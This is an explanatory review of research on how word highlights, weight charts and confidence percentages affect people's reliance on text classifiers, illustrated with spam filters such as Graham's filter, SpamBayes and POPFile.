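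The shaded words seem mostly to have made people more willing to accept labels, whether or not the labels were correct. People who saw them followed 78.7% of the labels. Together with their accuracy, this implies that they accepted about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, reached a similar conclusion about the displays from Lai and Tan's results.

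Lai and Tan also shaded words at random for one group. This group followed 73.4% of the labels, significantly more than people who saw only the label, so the mere presence of highlights was persuasive. Shading based on the real weights persuaded people more than random shading did, which means participants also responded to the weights themselves. The shading showed only the size of each weight, whereas a chart with positive and negative bars would also have shown whether the word counted towards *genuine* or *fake*.

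In later work described in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai (2022) coloured words green for genuine and red for deceptive, and gave people tutorials before they judged any reviews. Without further help, people who had taken any of the tutorials were more accurate than people who had taken none, but the difference was statistically significant for only two kinds of tutorial, one of which was a list of written guidelines.

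In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help when people have something to add, so they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on each set of reviews. All the groups with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw explanations, which for the reviews were highlighted words or phrases.

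People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, better than either the AI or people working alone (82%). People who also saw highlights for the recommended label judged 88% correctly. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

For the beer reviews and logic questions, the average combines two opposite effects, since explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI had labelled 42 reviews in each set correctly and 8 incorrectly. If highlights persuade someone to accept one more correct label and one more wrong one, their score stays the same, but their acceptance rate rises by 2.4 percentage points for correct labels and 12.5 for wrong ones.

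On the book reviews, by contrast, highlights for the recommended label raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less. Over-reliance may therefore be less of a problem in a familiar mailbox, where many errors are obvious, than in a task where people have little basis for disagreeing with the AI.

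Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both labels when the AI's confidence was below about 89%, and for only the recommended label when it was higher. This display made people less likely to agree with uncertain recommendations but did not significantly improve their accuracy. People who doubt a label still have to work out the right answer. Replacing LIME's phrases with ones chosen by one of the researchers also made no significant difference.

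A chart of positive and negative weights also shows evidence for both sides, so it might encourage the same caution, but these results give little reason to expect it to improve decisions.

### Which words make people overrule a classifier

Highlights can also affect whose classifications people overrule. Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 online workers to decide whether short biographies described professors or teachers, with help from a classifier. The researchers trained two logistic regression models on separate vocabularies. One used words relevant to the jobs, such as *faculty* and *kindergarten*, and the other used words that predicted gender, including pronouns, *husband* and *wife*. The researchers then selected 14 biographies that both models labeled the same way.

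A third of the participants saw highlights from the first model, a third saw highlights from the second, and a third saw only the labels. A highlight's colour showed which job the word favoured, and its intensity showed how important the word was. Everyone saw the same labels, so differences in how often people overruled them had to come from the highlights.

Accuracy was 56.9% with job-related highlights, 58.0% with gendered highlights and 59.5% without highlights. These differences were not statistically significant. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 8 of the 14 labels were correct, so accepting more or fewer of them at random would barely have changed people's scores. However, neither kind of highlight improved the ratio of wrong labels overruled to right labels overruled, either.

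In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga summarizes the experiment and reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule a label when they saw gendered highlights than when they saw job-related ones. Those who saw gendered highlights suspected bias and changed more labels that fitted the stereotypes of male professors and female teachers, including correct ones.

Without highlights, people mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the male professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 points to 9.7, partly because people mistook more male professors for teachers. Job-related highlights widened the gap. With them, people corrected fewer of the male teachers whom the classifier had labelled as professors, and overruled more correct labels for women.

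Email users might respond similarly to words that look suspicious. If a chart gives the tallest bar to *marta*, the hockey fan's signature, a user who finds a name a silly reason to choose a folder may overrule a correct decision to file the message in Hockey. A bar for *stanley* on the colleague's baseball message looks sensible, so the user may accept a wrong decision. In both cases, the user would be judging whether the word seems like a good reason instead of whether the folder is right.

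*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a broader review, is consistent with these experiments. It found that explanations based on feature importance rarely help a person working with an AI outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, and rarely help people rely on the AI only when it is right.

### What people do with a percentage

Confidence displays have been better than highlights at helping people decide when to rely on a model, at least when the percentages are accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested one with 72 online workers on a task that did not involve text. Participants saw eight facts about a person from a 1994 census, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their own prediction first and then chose whether to use the model's.

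The display showed confidence as the number of times out of ten the model was right about similar individuals. Without the display, people used the model's predictions about equally often at every level of confidence. Adding it led people to use the predictions much more often when confidence was above 80%, and if anything slightly less often when it was below 60%. The effect appeared even when people had to decide before seeing the model's prediction.

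This made people's reliance more appropriate but did not make their final answers more accurate. On their own, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they did worse than the model at every level of confidence. Because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them, a warning that the model might be wrong was of little use. The owner of a mailbox may gain more from such a warning, since they often know things about the sender or the subject that the classifier can't learn from word counts.

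Zhang and colleagues then replaced the confidence figure with a bar chart of Shapley values. Orange bars favoured a high income and blue bars a low one, and another bar showed the starting chance for a person with average values. People who saw the chart relied on the model about equally often at every level of confidence, as did people given no explanation, even though orange and blue bars that nearly cancel should in principle indicate a close case. But only nine people saw this chart, and the comparison groups were equally small, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

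The accuracy of the confidence percentages also matters. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model was well calibrated, and Bansal and colleagues corrected their text classifiers with isotonic regression. In each of Bansal's sets of 50 reviews, the 25 with the lowest confidence contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes, so a user could see where to be careful. An uncorrected naive Bayes display might show 99% or more beside most of the 50, which would make the riskier reviews hard to pick out.

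People seldom notice when an AI's confidence is too high or too low. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which some participants used an AI with overstated confidence and others used one with understated confidence. Only 26% of the first group recognised that the AI was overconfident, and 29% of the second recognised that it was underconfident. Most people in both groups thought the confidence was about right.

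The overstated figures still affected their decisions. People with the overconfident AI adopted 70% of its suggestions, compared with 57% for people with a well-calibrated one. Misuse, the experiment's measure of over-reliance, rose from 28% to 41%. Naive Bayes is usually overconfident too, so this is probably the most important result here for its confidence displays. Users are unlikely to notice that a percentage is inflated and may accept more wrong folders because of it.

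The wording of an accuracy figure also affects how often people follow a classifier. Lai and Tan told some participants that their classifier was only 50% accurate, which is no better than chance for two labels, yet these people still followed its labels more often than people who had no information about its accuracy. When the researchers added that the classifier was correct "5 out of 10 times", the share of labels people followed fell by about 10 percentage points, and the difference from the group without accuracy information disappeared. The figure described the classifier's overall accuracy, not its confidence in one review, but an email program could use similar wording for its confidence, such as "right about 86 times in 100", which might be easier to interpret than "86%".

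People also infer certainty from explanations that contain no numbers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers and explanations from three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) and estimate the probability that each answer was correct.

The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 50% equivalent to guessing. The internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, and people's estimates scored 59% to 60%. The models' calculations thus contained information about likely mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

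Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Random highlights had a similar effect in Lai and Tan's experiment. A longer list of words might therefore make a classifier seem more reliable, although neither experiment varied the number of words on a chart.

Explicit statements of uncertainty worked better. People thought an answer was less likely to be correct when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the ratings in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because few participants knew the subjects well enough to correct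 a mistake. Zhang and colleagues had found the same with income predictions.

### Reported trust and approval

People's opinions of a display are a poor substitute for the other measures. In Bansal's experiment, 70% of the people judging beer reviews found the AI's help useful when it came with phrases chosen by a researcher, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the logic questions. Yet the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of these tasks.

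People who saw overstated confidence accepted more wrong suggestions, but their stated trust in the AI did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. Surveying users about their trust would therefore not have revealed the harm.

On a scale from 1 to 5, Schoeffer's participants rated the fairness of the model with job-related highlights 3.5 on average and that of the model with gendered highlights 2.5. People who gave the lowest ratings overruled 52% of the labels, while those who gave the highest overruled 31%. But people with low ratings overruled more correct labels as well as more wrong ones, so their suspicion did not help them tell which labels were wrong.

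Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from different uses of the word "trust". Lai and Tan use it for the share of the model's labels that people follow, and Zhang and colleagues for how often people switch to the model's prediction or agree with it. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the program, and found that highlighted words lowered trust in a weak email classifier. That result does not contradict Lai and Tan's finding that highlights increased "trust" in a much stronger classifier, because the two experiments measured different things.

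## Use of the displays in working software

In most of the experiments, researchers put the explanations on the screen, but users of working software usually have to click to see one. The best record of how often they do comes from Proteome Analyst, a web service that predicts the properties of proteins. It began explaining its naive Bayes predictions in August 2002, with the kind of chart that Poulin and colleagues later described as part of ExplainD.

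Poulin and colleagues report that between October 2005 and March 2006, 12% of the pages people viewed on the site were explanation pages, and 38.6% of users opened at least one. Several users found errors in their training data through these pages. If a term counts towards the wrong category, a user can look up the training proteins that contain it and may find that one of them is mislabeled.

These logs don't show whether anyone understood the explanations, because someone who misread the tallest bar left the same record as someone who read it correctly. They also don't show whether users realised that a term far down the list, such as *transmembrane*, could reverse a decision. Finding a training error is better evidence of understanding, but the number who did so is given only as "several users", so the rate is unknown.

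The users were biologists, who could judge whether *inner membrane* was a sensible reason for a prediction and whose research may have depended on the answer. Their behaviour suggests that people outside machine learning will open explanations, and sometimes benefit from them, when individual results matter to them. It doesn't show that email users will study a chart to find out why a newsletter went to the wrong folder, although they, like the biologists, know the material being classified.

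### How often people want a reason

Users of everyday software seldom seem to want explanations. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied intelligent systems whose mistakes have minor consequences for the user. In interviews, 21 people indicated that they could often understand such systems without explanations, and that reading one usually didn't seem worth the effort. Another 14 people then kept diaries for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

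This result is compatible with the Proteome Analyst logs, because 7% is a share of occasions and 38.6% is a share of people. If each user looked at ten predictions and had a 5% chance of opening the explanation for each, about 40% of users would open at least one.

Asking people directly whether they want an explanation tends to produce higher estimates of demand. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), a survey of 66 software users, notes that people who are offered a particular explanation tend to accept it because they see no downside. Open questions avoid this problem but require people to imagine which explanations they might have wanted. Diaries and logs are closer to actual use.

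Spam filters only partly fit the description of a low-stakes system. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) considers losing a legitimate message ten times worse than receiving a piece of spam. He also expects people to check their spam folders less as filters improve. Users may therefore never see the mistakes that would make an explanation worth reading.

### Fifteen words that decide

The filter in Graham's essay produces a list that is both short and complete. It gives every word a spam probability, chooses the fifteen words whose probabilities are farthest from 0.5, and combines only those:

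P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

The formula has no prior. Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, explains that the proportion of spam in his mail varied too much from hour to hour to be useful, so he treated spam and good mail as equally likely. The logarithm of p/(1 − p) is then the word's weight of evidence, and the fifteen weights add up to the result. For one unusual piece of spam, Graham lists these probabilities, from which the weights follow:

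| Word | Spam probability | Weight of evidence for spam |
|---|---|---|
| madam, promotion, republic | 0.99 each | +4.60 each |
| enter | 0.908 | +2.28 |
| quality | 0.892 | +2.11 |
| investment | 0.857 | +1.79 |
| valuable | 0.823 | +1.54 |
| very | 0.148 | −1.75 |
| organization | 0.125 | −1.95 |
| supported, people's | 0.090 each | −2.31 each |
| sorry | 0.082 | −2.41 |
| standardization | 0.073 | −2.53 |
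| shortest, mandatory | 0.047 each | −3.00 each |

Before rounding, the positive weights total 21.51 and the negative ones 19.28. The difference of 2.23 corresponds to a spam probability of 90.3%, just above the filter's threshold of 90%. If a filter used every word, a list of its top fifteen would leave out part of the total.

Graham chose fifteen words because he thought that a filter using every word would miss long spam messages, and that spammers could fool it by adding random text. His aim was not to make the filter easier to explain.

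Even this complete list doesn't fully show which words the decision depended on. If the sender had left out *valuable*, the filter would have used the sixteenth most extreme word instead. The list omits that word because the filter didn't use it for this message. Its weight could be up to 1.54 in either direction, so the reader can tell only that the new result would be between 30% and 90%.

The list is enough to show that the filter would not have caught this message without *enter*. Removing the word would lower the total to −0.06, and even the most favourable replacement would raise the result to only about 82%, so the message would have reached the inbox. Yet Graham calls *enter* "a genuine miss", because it usually comes from instructions for unsubscribing and here had an innocent use, which means the filter's correct result depended on misreading the word.

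The choice of words can also be arbitrary. In a more typical piece of spam, more than fifteen words had the maximum probability of 0.99, and the filter used the first fifteen it encountered. Graham later reduced the number of ties by giving words that had occurred more than ten times a probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.9998, so that they took priority.

### Longer lists in SpamBayes and POPFile

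SpamBayes, an open-source filter that grew out of Graham's essay, had a command called "Show Spam Clues". *Show message tokens* (Pesonen and Meyer, 2003) records a user's complaint that the command left some words out and a developer's reply that it showed every clue used in the score. By default, the filter ignored words with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 and used at most 150 of the rest. With folders of equal size, *game* from the hockey example would have a probability of about 0.56, so SpamBayes would leave it out.

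SpamBayes' list of clues was complete but could be very long. One that Sole posted in *Duplicate messages handled differently...?* (2005) had 121 clues, more than twice the maximum of 50 words that the EluciDebug team thought a user should have to see.

Each clue came with the number of good and spam messages that contained it, so users could see how much data it was based on. But to interpret these counts, they had to consider how many messages of each kind the filter had been trained on. In Sole's list, *reply* appeared in 21 good messages and 31 spam messages, yet it counted as evidence of good mail. Sole had trained the filter on 132 good messages and 648 spam messages, so the word occurred in 16% of the good mail and only 5% of the spam.

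SpamBayes also combined its clues differently. Peters (2003), in *How low can you go?*, writes that when there is strong evidence on both sides, Bayesian combination tends towards "an absurd level of confidence", whether or not its guess is right. SpamBayes instead used a chi-square method to calculate separate scores for spam, S, and for good mail, H:

combined score = (1 + S − H) / 2

This method gives an S of about 0.97 and an H of about 0.92 for Graham's fifteen probabilities, so the combined score is 52% instead of 90%. SpamBayes would label the message "unsure", its category for scores between 20% and 90%.

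The chi-square method makes the percentage more cautious but also ambiguous. A score of 50% can mean that the filter found no useful evidence or that it found a great deal on both sides. Meyer (2006), in *Training on unusual ham*, discusses a newsletter that scored 50% because both S and H were 1. The user could see this conflict on the clue page but not from the percentage alone. The method also makes the clues harder to interpret, because their weights no longer add up to the score.

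POPFile sorted mail into any number of categories, called buckets, and used every word in a message to do so. According to its documentation, it multiplied the words' probabilities by a prior based on the number of words in each bucket, not the number of messages. In the hockey example, that would give Hockey a prior of 57% instead of 60%.

POPFile (2003) coloured each word in a message by the bucket for which it was most relevant, but the colour did not show how strongly the word counted towards that bucket. According to POPFile's *Buckets Tab*, a lookup page gave each word's frequency, probability and score in every bucket. The program could also show a table of these figures for a message, but its source code hid the table by default.

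POPFile's confidence display shows how extreme the probabilities from uncorrected naive Bayes can be. The help page *How do I interpret the bucket probability in the detailed message history view?* tells users that the winning bucket may have a probability of 1 while another has 3.782315e-144, which is a decimal point followed by 143 zeros before the first nonzero digit. A message in the hockey example would need about 160 words as strong as *stanley* to reach such a figure. The page says a probability of 1 means that POPFile is "quite certain" and doesn't warn that the certainty may be exaggerated.

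### Explanations calculated after the decision

Both programs could show evidence that did not match the decision it seemed to explain. When a user moves one of two similar messages out of the spam bucket, the word probabilities for the other message also change. POPFile's documentation warns that the second message may still carry its original label while its displayed probabilities favour another bucket. Reclassifying every old message after each correction would have taken too much computation, so version 0.22 displayed a notice when the result had changed.

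The same thing would happen in the hockey example. If the owner moves "stanley cup game" to Baseball, the odds of Hockey for an identical second message fall from 90:1 to about 47:1. A chart drawn after the correction gives *stanley* a weight of 1.67, but the classifier used 2.08 when it filed the second message.

SpamBayes users ran into this problem. One asked why the filter had not caught messages with scores of 100%. Meyer (2004), in *Question about the score of spam suspects*, answered that clicking "Delete as Spam" trained the filter on the message and then rescored it. Sole had compared two apparently identical messages, one in the spam folder and one in the folder for review, and found that their clues looked identical too. The review message had a score of 100%, far too high for that folder, so retraining may have changed its score as well.

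An explanation calculated this way can be correct for the current classifier but not for the one that made the decision. To explain the original decision, a program has to store the word probabilities it used at the time.

### What people did with the clues

The SpamBayes documentation (2009) advised users puzzled by a result to look at the clues and, if those did not explain it, to send them to the mailing list. The replies show what experienced readers could learn from the clues, though people who write to a mailing list are hardly typical users.

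In one case, the clues exposed a training error, as they had in Proteome Analyst. Many distinctive words in a spam message had each appeared in exactly one good message. Another member of the list, rather than the mailbox's owner, noticed this and concluded that SpamBayes had already learned from a copy of the message as good mail. Norton (2003), in *Sample spam clues for white-on-white message*, agreed and suspected that automatic rules in Outlook had moved the copy.

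The displays also showed double counting, in which words from a single source are treated as separate evidence. In a reply to another user, skip (2008) noticed in *Spam Clues* that words such as *virus*, *checked* and *database* contributed a lot to a wrong score. They seemed to come from a notice that antivirus software added to incoming mail. Each word was weak evidence of good mail, but ten of them together would multiply the odds of good mail by more than 500 in a plain naive Bayes calculation. A user looking only for the strongest clue would probably have missed this.

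Even a developer could find a clue hard to interpret. In *Spambayes repeatedly classifies messages frommailing list as SPAM despite multiple (20+) recoveries*, Meyer (2003) was surprised that *cannot* had a spam probability of 0.64 when it had occurred in 171 good messages and only one spam message. In a reply that Schwarz (2003) quotes in the same discussion, Meyer attributed this to an adjustment for unequal amounts of training mail. The raw counts are also misleading. Another clue had appeared in 17,079 good messages, so *cannot* occurred in at most about 1% of the good mail. If the user had trained the filter on fewer than 100 spam messages, the word would have been more frequent in spam.

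### Word-level reasons in current products

Filters that still use word evidence often summarise it. Apache's *Why do the message score and the number of stars show something different?* includes a sample SpamAssassin report in which the Bayesian classifier has one line. That line gives a spam probability of 99 to 100% and adds 5.0 points to a total of 8.6. The message needed 5.0 points to count as spam, so without that line it would have scored 3.6 and passed. A reader can see that the decision depended on the Bayesian classifier but not which words were responsible.

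Like SpamBayes and POPFile, some other tools show detailed evidence only when the user asks for it. The manual for VPOP3, a mail server from PSCS, describes a section where the user can run a Bayesian analysis of a single message. K9, a spam filter for individual users, has a button that lists statistics for each word in an open email.

Newer security products may explain other kinds of evidence. Sophos' *View quarantined message details* describes a button that produces an AI-written summary of a message's security analysis, including checks on whether the message came from the domain it claims. The summary can help someone decide whether to release a message from quarantine, but it does not list the words that counted for or against the message.
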